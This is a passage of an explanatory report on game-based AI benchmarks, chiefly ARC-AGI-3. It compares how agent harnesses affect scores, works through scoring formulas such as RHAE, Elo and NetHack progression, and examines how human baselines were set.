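The Provider Adapter, which scored higher, also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort. At maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

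Many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9%, scored with the Provider Adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's official score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake. Astra still improved on Sol by about 55 percentage points in that harness. Nobody has published a score for Sol on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, so the improvement there is unknown.

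### Harnesses for the public games

Other developers added much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program. The model first turns the grid into objects and the relations between them. It then writes code for how each action changes those objects, and checks the code against everything that has happened so far. If the code predicts that a square will move up and the square stays put, the model has to revise the rules, perhaps by adding walls. Once the predictions hold, it can use the program to plan without taking actions in the real game.

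NVIDIA's AVO relies less on an explicit model of the game. It interacts with the game directly and uses memory and a supervisor to keep working over long periods. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that AVO with Claude Opus 5 had completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. VISTA, a harness whose design NVIDIA drew on, needed 7,542 actions for the same levels with the same model. AVO received only text grids, while VISTA mainly used pictures, so a capable model with enough support can play these games well from numbers. The two systems also differ in their memory and other software, and NVIDIA warns that the 12% difference in actions cannot be attributed to any one cause.

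The following scores are all for the 25 public games.

| Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | 95.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | 98.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | 100 |
| No model | Foundation's replay of human moves | 100 |

The three rows for Sol are the most informative. Keeping the model's memory intact added 25 points, and Schema's method of writing and testing programs added another 57. Zeng and colleagues reran weak games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, so some of those 57 points come from second attempts. Even so, most of the increase probably comes from the harness.

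As the last row illustrates, a high score on the public games does not show that an agent would learn a new one. Nothing suggests that Schema or AVO replays stored solutions, but their developers could adjust the software until it worked on these games. Prime Agent's gain on the public games did not carry over to the hardest games of *DiG-bench*.

NVIDIA presents AVO as taking Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's official test, so the two scores were obtained with different games, harnesses and reasoning settings. In the text of its article, NVIDIA warns readers not to treat the difference as AVO's contribution. Strands Agents makes a similar comparison for its open-source software, which scored 99.95% with Opus 5 and completed every level. Outside developers can run only the public games themselves, so this score is almost certainly for the public set too.

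### Results on hidden games

The ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, is a better test of whether harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 work on games in the benchmark that their developers have not seen. Competitors submit a complete agent, which plays hidden games without internet access. They cannot call the large commercial models, so they have to run open models on limited hardware.

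Frieder's agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Kaggle publishes these scores during the contest but keeps the games hidden. The agent ran a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model was not trained on the test games, so the agent could keep what it learned only in its context window and its own files.

This score is much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the official harness, although the games, model and computing limits were all different. It weakens the Foundation's early finding that special harnesses do not help on unseen games. However, the harness was not solely responsible for the score, because Frieder also trained the model on recordings of the agent's own play and used reinforcement learning for one of the selected submissions. The paper concludes that many separate choices produced the result.

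Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results the Foundation released on 4 December. When ARC Prize awarded the contest's first milestone prize, it described The Duck, an agent from the same group in which a small open model played by writing and running Python. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the best-paper prize with a different way to handle limited history. Their harness keeps a complete record of the model's observations and actions, which the model searches with code. Nothing is lost to truncation or a poor summary, but the model has to search for the right things.

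GPT-6.2 Astra was the first commercial model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6 .2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. The next table lists ARC Prize's official results. Faisal does not say which set of games produced the scores in the last three rows, but the official leaderboard uses the semi-private set.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
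|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

Nine months after its release, ARC-AGI-3 is close to solved by models that can keep their reasoning, but the same models fall well short when they cannot. The Provider Adapter is also no longer useful for comparing these models, because GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by only 2.5 points with it, compared with 20.5 points in the Standard harness.

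### A common harness or the provider's own?

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair comparison across providers. Every model receives the same information and must select what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The harness also keeps outside engineering to a minimum, so better scaffolding cannot explain Astra's 55-point lead over Sol.

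Using the same software for every model may handicap some more than others, so it does not isolate differences between the models themselves. OpenAI trained Sol to rely on its earlier reasoning, which the harness removed. A model that usually writes its thoughts into the visible reply would lose less. Writing good notes is a real skill, and Astra's compact notation shows that a model can be very good at it, but it is a narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game.

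There was also some doubt about whether all the models were tested under the same conditions. The July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Hidden tools on a provider's servers would also make the conditions unequal.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark should use the same settings as OpenAI's products, because those are the settings people use. Astra's results support this, since the Provider Adapter scored higher than the Standard harness at every level of effort and cost less. A developer would have little reason to choose the Standard harness for real work. The adapter's features are also public, and the use of semi-private games gives some assurance that its score does not come from prior knowledge of the test.

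Keeping the model's reasoning between turns arguably also makes the comparison with people fairer, because human testers remember why they made their last move. Code execution makes the comparison less fair, because the testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

If models are to be tested as deployed, it is hard to decide which software counts as part of the deployment. Compaction is a setting in OpenAI's API, but a customer may also use a model through a coding agent with files, a sandbox and a supervisor. Strands Agents describes its software as a production toolkit, and NVIDIA built AVO for other work. Chollet's rule would exclude software made for ARC-AGI-3, but it is unclear whether it would also exclude a general agent that someone has connected to the games through a new interface.

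The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outside researchers first applied the technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. The Foundation predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would keep moving into the models and their APIs, and the argument over compaction supported this prediction within months.

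The choice of harness affects comparisons between models because it raises their scores by different amounts: 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. There is weaker evidence that it also changes their order. In *Legal Is Not Good*, the test on a newly written strategy game, two models changed places when the harness changed. The confidence intervals were wide, so the reversal could be due to chance, and a firmer answer would need many more games.

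The official ARC-AGI-3 results contain no confirmed reversal in ranking either, since GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini in both harnesses. A reversal is still possible with Claude Fable 5.2, which leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but could at best tie with it using the Provider Adapter, where GPT-6.2 Astra already has 100%.

ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score with clear labels, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two harnesses. This is sensible because the scores measure different things. The Standard score shows how models perform with a minimal common interface. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what a developer can get from the model.

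The labels help only if people quote them with the scores. Reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% left out Astra's label, and the comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% left out both the labels and the set of games. Anyone who quotes an ARC-AGI-3 score needs to give the harness, the set of games and the reasoning effort along with the model's name. For an agent with custom software, other people also need the code to check what the harness contributes and whether it contains hints about the games. Strands Agents published its code, which makes these checks possible.

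## Turning play into a score

A benchmark's scoring rule converts the moves and game states recorded during a run into a number. Suppose an agent reaches the flagpole in a Mario level but takes four times as long as a good player. The agent scores 100% if the benchmark measures completion, 25% if it divides the player's time by the agent's, and about 6% if it squares that ratio. The table lists the main kinds of measure.

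| Measure | Example | What raises the score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game points | Atari games | Whatever the game's designers chose to reward | Whether the player is any closer to winning |
| Completion | *DiG-bench* | Reaching the goal | How far failed runs got |
| Milestones | Checkpoints in VideoGameBench | Getting past chosen points | Progress between those points |
| Normalised progress | GameWorld | Getting closer to a numerical target | How many attempts it took |
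| Efficiency | ARC-AGI-3 | Finishing in fewer actions | Thinking between actions |
| Time to finish | SpeedrunBench | Finishing in fewer frames | Runs that never finish |
| Win rate or rating | Pokémon battles | Beating opponents | How strong the opponents are |

### Points, milestones and opponents

Game points are the easiest measure to collect, because the game already calculates them. A good result may be 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another, so researchers rescale points before combining results across games, often as human-normalised scores. An agent can also gain points without progressing through the game. If a level keeps producing new coins, the agent can raise its score indefinitely by staying there.

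Scoring by completion avoids this problem but gives every failed run a zero. Milestones give partial credit, but the score depends on where the designers put them. The first checkpoint that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in Kirby's Dream Land is 4.8% of the way through the game. An agent that dies one screen earlier scores zero, as does one that never leaves the starting position.

A win rate depends on the opponent. In Orak's real-time StarCraft II test, GPT-4o had a perfect score on the easy level and zero on the hard one. Ratings deal with this by taking the strength of each opponent into account. In the Elo system, which began in chess, the expected result for player A against player B is

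1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected result of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one.

A rating measures a player's strength relative to one group of opponents, so ratings from separate leaderboards are not comparable. If every agent in the group improves equally, no rating changes. A single number cannot describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles are a particular risk in games such as Pokémon, where one type of team can counter another.

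### Progress towards a target

Every GameWorld task has a starting score *b* and a target score τ, such as a number of coins or a distance. Ouyang and colleagues take the best score that the agent reached at any point in the run, *q*_max, and calculate

progress = (*q*_max − *b*) / (τ − *b*),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent starts with no coins and has to collect 20. It collects 12 and dies, the harness resets the level, and it collects 7 more before its 100 actions run out. Its progress is 12/20, or 60%. The second attempt neither adds to the first nor replaces it.

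Ouyang and colleagues keep the best point so that one early mistake does not ruin a run. Progress therefore describes an agent's best attempt, not its typical one. An agent that takes risks and fails quickly gets several attempts from the same budget, and only the most successful one counts. The percentage also depends on the target. Collecting 12 coins scores 60% if the task asks for 20 but 30% if it asks for 40, so the same percentage on two tasks may not reflect equally good play.

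The same runs can make a model look fairly close to a human novice when scored by progress but far behind when scored by success rate. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, made about 65% as much progress as the novice player but completed only 38% as many tasks (21.2% against 55.3%).

The two measures can also rank agents differently. On the 35 arcade tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B made more progress than any other computer-use agent (31.4%) but completed only two tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 27.2% progress and completed three. A one-task difference is not good evidence that Claude is better at finishing arcade games. When most runs fail, a success rate contains little information, so partial credit is useful for scoring weak agents.

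### Measuring progress in NetHack

GameWorld sets a target for each task, but a full game of NetHack is too long and varied for a simple target. The player descends through dozens of dungeon levels, retrieves an amulet and climbs back out, which the game calls ascending. NetHack's own points system rewards killing monsters, identifying objects, eating, collecting gold and items, and ascending.

Paglieri and colleagues rejected these points as a measure of progress because winning scores range from a few hundred thousand to several million. A player who wins quickly can have fewer points than one who wins slowly after killing everything along the way. An agent could also collect points on the early levels without getting much closer to winning.

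They replaced the points with a scale based on a large collection of human games. For each game, they recorded the deepest dungeon level the player reached, the character's highest experience level (which rises as it defeats monsters), and whether the player won by ascending. They then estimated, for each dungeon level and each experience level, the chance that a player who reached it went on to win. The start of the game counts as 0% and ascending as 100%. An agent's score is the higher of the two percentages for the dungeon level and experience level it reached.

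For example, suppose that 3% of the people who reached a certain dungeon level went on to win, and that 5% of those who reached a certain experience level did. An agent that reached both would score 5%. Its own chance of winning may be lower, because the people who got that far generally knew how to survive there. An agent that runs straight for the stairs can earn the same credit for depth with a character too weak to last.

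The scale also gives weak agents similar scores because it is based on the chance of winning, and beginners rarely win even after surviving the first few levels. Of the 13 models that Paglieri and colleagues tested on text alone in 2024, seven scored exactly zero and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 1.57%. The best single run, by Gemini 1.5 Pro with images, reached only dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. These scores show that all the agents were far from winning, but they are a poor guide to which agent played the opening best.

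### How ARC-AGI-3 calculates its score

NetHack's progression measure does not depend on how long an agent takes. RHAE, the ARC-AGI-3 score, combines how far an agent gets with how many actions it uses. For each level the agent finishes, RHAE divides the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. A level the agent does not finish scores zero.

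The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that an agent can sometimes finish the easy first levels by luck, while the later ones require a fuller understanding of the game.

The next table applies these rules to an invented game with five levels. Real games have at least six, but the calculation is the same.

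| Level and weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Efficiency | Squared | Weight × squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | | 5.5 |

The agent finished 80% of the levels but scores 5.5/15, or 36.7%. The fifth level, which it did not finish, carries a third of the weight, so the agent could have scored at most 10/15, or 66.7%, without it. Its extra actions on levels 2 and 4 would lower this to 46.7% if the efficiencies were not squared. Squaring them lowers the score by another ten percentage points.

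ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ greatly in length. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the score used total actions for the game, five wasted actions on level 6 would add more to the total than completing level 1.

Two limits apply to agents that beat the human baseline. The first caps each level's score at 1.15. Without it, an agent that found a two-action shortcut through a 20-action level would have an efficiency of 10, which would outweigh the rest of the game. The second caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completed the first four of five levels with a score of 1.15 on each would otherwise get 11.5/15, or 76.7%. The cap lowers this to 66.7%, so very fast play on early levels cannot make up for failing the last one. The benchmark score is the plain average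 over all games.

### Two readings of the 1.15 cap

Sources differ on the maximum score for a level. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps efficiency at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of about 132%, but the text on the same page gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's scoring guide also gives a maximum of 1.15 per level for an agent that beats the human baseline, and its release notes for the benchmark's software describe raising the level cap from 100% to 115%.

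The printed formula is therefore probably wrong, and the cap probably applies after squaring. An agent would then reach the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline, rather than the 13% fewer that the printed formula requires. The phrase "1.15x human baseline" in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) could describe either version.

The difference matters for agents near the top of the scale. Suppose an agent plays the first four levels of the invented game fast enough to reach the cap on each. If the cap is applied after squaring, the agent can take up to 59 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could take up to 83. Calculating RHAE from the formula alone could therefore give some strong agents a perfect score that they would not get under the official rules.

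The rules have also changed. Before 9 March 2026, the software used neither squaring nor level weights, and the invented agent's play would have scored 60%. On 14 April, ARC Prize raised the level cap from 100% to 115% and replaced the old baseline, the second-best human result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100%, even by beating it easily on all the others. Under the old baseline, one unlucky early choice could decide a player's score, because someone else's lucky run had set the standard.

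The April changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point overall, but they can raise the score on a single level much more. If the second-best person needed 10 actions and the median person 14, the score of an agent that took 20 would rise from 25% to 49%. Scores from before and after the changes are therefore not strictly comparable, especially for agents in the middle of the range, where a higher baseline adds the most points.

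### Should the score be squared?

*ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions as a way to separate near-human play from much less efficient play. With squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person earns 25% of the credit instead of 50%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1% instead of 10%. An agent that tries moves almost at random until something works therefore gets very little credit for finishing a level.

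Penalizing brute-force search is a better reason to count actions than to square the result. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person already scores badly without squaring. Squaring takes the most points from agents that need about twice as many actions, which are probably not searching blindly. Such an agent may have tested one wrong theory before finding the right one. Success weighted by Path Length, the robot-navigation measure that inspired RHAE, does not use squaring. It multiplies success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took.

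A critic quoted in a Hacker News discussion of *ARC-AGI-3* objects that the score does not show how many levels a model completed. A model with an RHAE of 25% may have finished every level of every game using twice as many actions as humans, or it may have matched human efficiency in a quarter of the games and finished no levels in the rest. The score therefore does not distinguish a model that learns every game slowly from one that cannot learn most of them.

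Squaring can put an agent that completed fewer levels ahead of one that completed more. Suppose a second agent plays the invented game, matches the human baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth. It scores 6/15, or 40%, and beats the first agent's 36.7% despite completing one level fewer. Without squaring, the first agent would lead by 46.7% to 40%. *ARC-AGI-3* presents the limit on each game's score as a guarantee that completing more levels always brings a reward. Completing another level always raises an agent's own score, but the agent can still score lower than one that completed fewer levels.

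In a post on the forum LessWrong, the user momom2 argues that the square and the heavy weights on late levels make RHAE informative mainly near human performance, and calls it close to a binary measure of whether an agent matches the best human. This is an exaggeration, because the baseline is not the best human result and an agent that takes 1.5 times as many actions as the human baseline still earns 44% for the level. The software company Symbolica (2026) published results for each public game in March, and its agent scored between 77.59% and 97.6% on four of the games it won.

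The criticism is stronger for weak agents. At the launch in March, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, and readers could not tell from those scores whether the models had finished a few early levels slowly or finished almost none. Squaring also magnifies any error in the baseline. If luck makes the human count 10% too high, the agent's score for the level is 21% too high.

RHAE is also less informative about the strongest agents, because no game can score more than 100%. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels and scored 100.00. NVIDIA's agent also reached 100% on those levels, so RHAE cannot separate the two, but their total action counts could.

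Scores are also hard to compare when agents learn from one another, as they do in Bedi's project. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. RHAE counts the actions in the scored run, so the exploration that went into the manuals did not lower Gemini's score. The score is evidence that Gemini can use a good manual, but it is not comparable with the score of an agent or person who has to discover the rules.

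Publishing the number of completed levels next to each RHAE score would answer the most serious objection with almost no extra work, since the software already records that number. Readers could then see whether an agent lost points by failing levels or by taking too many actions. They would also be less likely to compare RHAE scores with those from the earlier ARC benchmarks, which measure the share of puzzles solved. The Decoder points out that the two are not comparable.

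### Time to finish

SpeedrunBench measures time instead of actions. It counts the frames that the game draws before the player reaches a goal, and fewer is better.

Pokémon Blue is the clearest example from Fujinuma and colleagues. In the online setting, where agents choose moves from screenshots, three of the four reached the first gym badge.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Compared with the human record |
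|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 times as long |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 times as long |

All three agents would score 100% on a completion measure, although Grok took three times as long as Opus. At about 60 frames a second, Opus needed 44 minutes of game time and the record holder 11. The record is a demanding comparison because it was set by a specialist who had practiced the route, while the agents were playing the game through. The differences between the agents may be partly due to luck, since each figure seems to come from a single run and even Opus lost a lot of time when its whole team was defeated twice.

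Kimi K3, the fourth agent, got stuck after about half of the 13 milestones on the way to the badge, so it has no finishing time to average. Leaving unfinished games out of an agent's average would reward it for failing on the games where it is slowest. RHAE avoids this by scoring unfinished levels as zero. A speed score could do the same by dividing the record time by the agent's time and counting an unfinished game as zero. Opus would then score 25%, Sol 14%, Grok 8% and Kimi zero.

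In the offline settings, the agent submits a complete list of moves on each turn without seeing the screen, and its fastest run counts. Fujinuma and colleagues gave eleven agents 200 turns on the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game. The agents played once from scratch and once with a slow example to improve, a 9,498-frame run that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced online.

| Agent | Best result from scratch (frames) | Best result from the slow example (frames) |
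|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,844 | 9,428 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1,845 | 8,412 |
| GLM 5.2 | 2,405 | 8,887 |

Eight of the eleven agents reached the goal from scratch, and all eight finished much faster than they did with the example. The slowest result from scratch, 2,405 frames, was 3.5 times as fast as the best result from the example. Fujinuma and colleagues suggest that an agent given a working run makes small changes to it and keeps its slow route, whereas an agent starting from scratch can find a better one. This is plausible because a large change to a working list of moves will usually break it.

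The other three agents, which used Gemini 3.7 Flash, Inkling and Inkling-Small, never reached the goal from scratch but finished slowly when given the example. The result comes from a single level and an unusually poor example, so it does not show that examples are harmful in general. A faster example might have helped all eleven agents.

The starting point affected the results much more than the choice of model did. When the eight successful agents started from scratch, their results were within 561 frames of one another, but each did more than 6,000 frames worse when it started from the example. A leaderboard that mixed the two settings would mostly show which agents had received the example.

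The number of test runs also matters. When Fujinuma and colleagues let agents test many versions of a run in each turn, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record on the first level of Super Mario Land. These tests started from human runs rather than the agent's own, so the extra testing may not explain the whole improvement. Researchers should still report the number of attempts with each finishing time, since an agent that plays a level thousands of times has had far more practice than one that plays it 200 times.

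Some benchmarks report the improvement over a starting run instead of the final time, but that score depends even more on the starting run. GPT-5.6 Sol started from an 18,834-frame run through all of Super Mario Bros. that expert players had already made near-optimal, and it saved three frames in 200 turns. This improvement of less than 0.02% may well have been harder to achieve than the 24.4% that Kimi K3 gained on the Pokémon route by avoiding a defeat.

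### Averaging across games

Most benchmarks combine the results from all their games into one score. Averaging raw frame counts would not work, because Pokémon takes tens of thousands of frames and a SuperTux level about two thousand, so SuperTux would hardly affect the average. Even when the results are rescaled, the type of average used can determine which agent ranks first.

The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by the number of games. The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of games is even. The *interquartile mean* leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The table gives invented human-normalised scores for three agents on eight games, with each agent's scores sorted from lowest to highest.

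| Agent | Scores on eight games (%) | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 400 | **70** | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0, 0, 10, 60, 60, 60, 60, 70 | 40 | **60** | 47.5 |
| C | 30, 40, 50, 50, 50, 70, 70, 80 | 55 | 50 | **55** |

Each agent ranks first on one of the three averages. A has the highest mean because of a single game that it plays four times as well as the human baseline. B has the highest median, which would not change if its score of 10 fell to zero. C has the highest interquartile mean because it plays reasonably well on most games. But this average also ignores an agent's two worst games, so B's two zeros do not lower its score. None of the three averages shows an agent's lowest scores, which a reader would need to judge whether it can handle every game in the set.

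GameWorld and ARC-AGI-3 use the plain mean. This is safer for them than for Atari points because no task or game can score more than 100%, which limits how far one high result can raise the mean. Human-normalised scores have no upper limit, so RL researchers often prefer the median or the interquartile mean for them.

A plain mean also depends on which games the designers included. GameWorld has eight platform games and four simulations, so platform games as a group count twice as much as simulations. On the published mean for computer-use agents, Qwen3-VL-235B leads UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 31.4% to 31.1%. If each of the five genres counted equally, UI-TARS would lead, 28.4% to 28.2%. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between reruns, so the two agents are best treated as tied.

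Equal weights do not give every game an equal influence on the ranking either. Each of BALROG's six environments counts for a sixth of the text-only average, but the models that played all six scored between 0% and about 1.2% on NetHack, the hardest game in the suite, and between 0% and 42% on TextWorld. NetHack could therefore change a model's average by at most 0.2 points, compared with seven for TextWorld, so it had almost no effect on which model came first.

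## Human baselines: who played, and under what conditions

The same game result can look superhuman or poor, depending on whose play researchers compare it with. This problem arose early in Atari research, where the standard comparison for years was with a single person.

### From one tester to the world record

RL researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalised scores, calculated as

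score = 100% × (*A* − *R*) / (*H* − *R*),

where *A* is the agent's points, *R* is the points from random play and *H* is the human baseline. The usual values of *H* come from the 2015 paper on the Deep Q-Network, for which one professional games tester played the games. An agent can therefore exceed 100% on a game because it plays very well or because that game did not suit the tester.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argue that the tester played far below the level of the best humans, and that claims of superhuman play based on the tester's scores are misleading. They propose using the world record for each game as the baseline instead.

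Suppose random play earns 200 points in a game, the tester 1,200, the record holder 20,200 and an agent 2,200. The agent's normalized score is (2,200 − 200) / (1,200 − 200), or 200%, against the tester and (2,200 − 200) / (20,200 − 200), or 10%, against the record.

Toromanoff and colleagues found human records for 58 of the 61 games they used. If the tester's score counts as 100%, the median record is about 4,400%, while the median for Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to the Deep Q-Network, was about 200%. If the record counts as 100% instead, Rainbow's median was 4.2%. It beat the record in only two games.

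Records are an imperfect baseline too. A record is the best result anyone has registered, whereas the agent's score is an average over many games. Record holders also played for hours, while most researchers stopped their agents after 5 or 30 minutes. The time limit matters most in games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies and keeps gaining points. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the limit and stopped a game only after five minutes without reward. With everything else unchanged, Rainbow's median score rose from 2.61% to 2.83% of the records, so the shorter playing time explains very little of the gap between Rainbow and the records.

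Later agents came closer to the human records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four with median scores between about 25% and 51% of the records. Comparison with the tester can still show whether an agent plays as well as one competent person, but a claim that it plays better than any human requires comparison with the record.

### What researchers should report about the players

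*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, but its rules for human baselines apply equally well to games. Researchers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe what resources participants had and how the human test differed from the AI test. If they summarize the human results with a statistic other than the mean or the one they use for the model, they should explain why.

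The last rule matters because game benchmarks use very different human statistics. The table compares four benchmarks from earlier sections. The details for AI GAMESTORE, by Ying and colleagues, come from *VISTA* (2026), a paper on an agent harness that uses the same games.

| Benchmark | Players | Conditions | Human figure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | About ten members of the public per game | First attempt, up to 30 minutes per game | Median number of actions among people who finished the level |
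| AI GAMESTORE | 106 people recruited online, ten games each | Two minutes per game | Median score |
| GameWorld | Two computer-science postgraduates | 100 key presses or clicks per task | Each player's own result |
| SpeedrunBench | Record holders | Specialist play | Verified record |

A score of 50% represents a different level of play in each row. In AI GAMESTORE, a person who needs a minute to learn the controls has used half the session, so the median score is probably well below what the same people could reach with practice. The models score less than 10%, so they are far behind beginners. In SpeedrunBench, a model that scores well below the record could still be playing better than most people can.

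### The ARC-AGI-3 study

The human study for ARC-AGI-3 is much larger than the others in the table. The ARC Prize Foundation tested people in 90-minute sessions, several times a week, at a center in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for each game they finished. They came from a range of professions, and the Foundation did not select them for any special skill.

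ARC Prize says nobody mentioned AI testing or the organization's name during the sessions. Participants received the same short prompt and information about available actions as the models. Each person had one attempt per game. They could restart the current level at any time but could not return to a finished level. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended after 30.

The Foundation excluded the sessions of a small group who rushed through the games and abandoned difficult ones to look for easier ones. It counted a session as an attempt only if the player had taken more than 30 actions. Both rules are reasonable ways to remove people who were not really trying, but they also leave quick failures out of the human success rate, such as a person who pressed 20 keys, understood nothing and gave up, while a model's failed runs always count.

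The published participant totals differ. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, 135 of which are in the benchmark. ARC Prize reports 458 in its release of the human data. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from the exclusions or from different cut-off dates. It has little effect on the scores, because each game's baseline depends on about ten people.

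The payment scheme probably matters more. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer actions. They had 90 minutes to play about nine games, so it made sense to try things quickly instead of studying the board before each move. Some still restarted levels they had already worked out in order to solve them more efficiently. If the Foundation had paid people to save actions, they would probably have used fewer, which would have lowered both the human baseline and the models' scores.

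### Whose result is the median?

In April 2026, the median replaced the second-best result as the ARC-AGI-3 baseline. ARC Prize calculates the median using only the testers who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle action counts.

Suppose ten people try a level. Five complete it, in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and the other five never do. The baseline is 30 actions, which only three of the ten match or beat.

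The baseline is therefore harder to match on levels that fewer people complete. The next table applies the rule to the last level of five public games, using the numbers of players and full solutions that ARC Prize published.

| Game | Players | Completed the last level | Place that sets the baseline | Share of all players who did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | Sixth | 60% |
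| sc25 | 15 | 10 | Sixth | 40% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | Fourth | 31% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | Eighth | 15% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | Second | 14% |

An agent that matches the baseline on the last level has played about as well as a typical tester in r11l, but as well as the top one in seven in bp35. The ten best testers at bp35 all completed at least six of its nine levels, but only two completed all nine.

Changing from the second-best result to the median also made no difference on levels that only two or three people completed, because the median there is the second-best result. This applies to the last level of five of the 25 public games.

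The new baseline's effect on the models' scores is difficult to measure. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores at the March launch: 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. ARC Prize later gave scores of 0.1% to 0.5% for the leading launch models. Opus 4.6's score doubled to 0.50%, moving it from third place to first.

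Rescoring the old runs could explain the change for Opus. RHAE squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so a baseline about 41% higher would double the score. Rescoring is a poor explanation for Grok, whose score before rounding would have had to rise at least tenfold, from less than 0.005% to at least 0.05%, which would require baselines more than three times as high on the levels it completed. ARC Prize may therefore have rerun some of the models, but its announcement of the new baseline mentions no new runs.

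The update that introduced the new baseline also replaced the versions of many public games, including r11l, vc33 and tu93, according to ARC Prize's release notes. The notes identify the versions only by code, so readers can't tell from them whether the games became easier or harder. Differences between scores from before and after the update may therefore reflect new game versions and new runs as well as the new baseline.

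### "100% solvable" and the average tester

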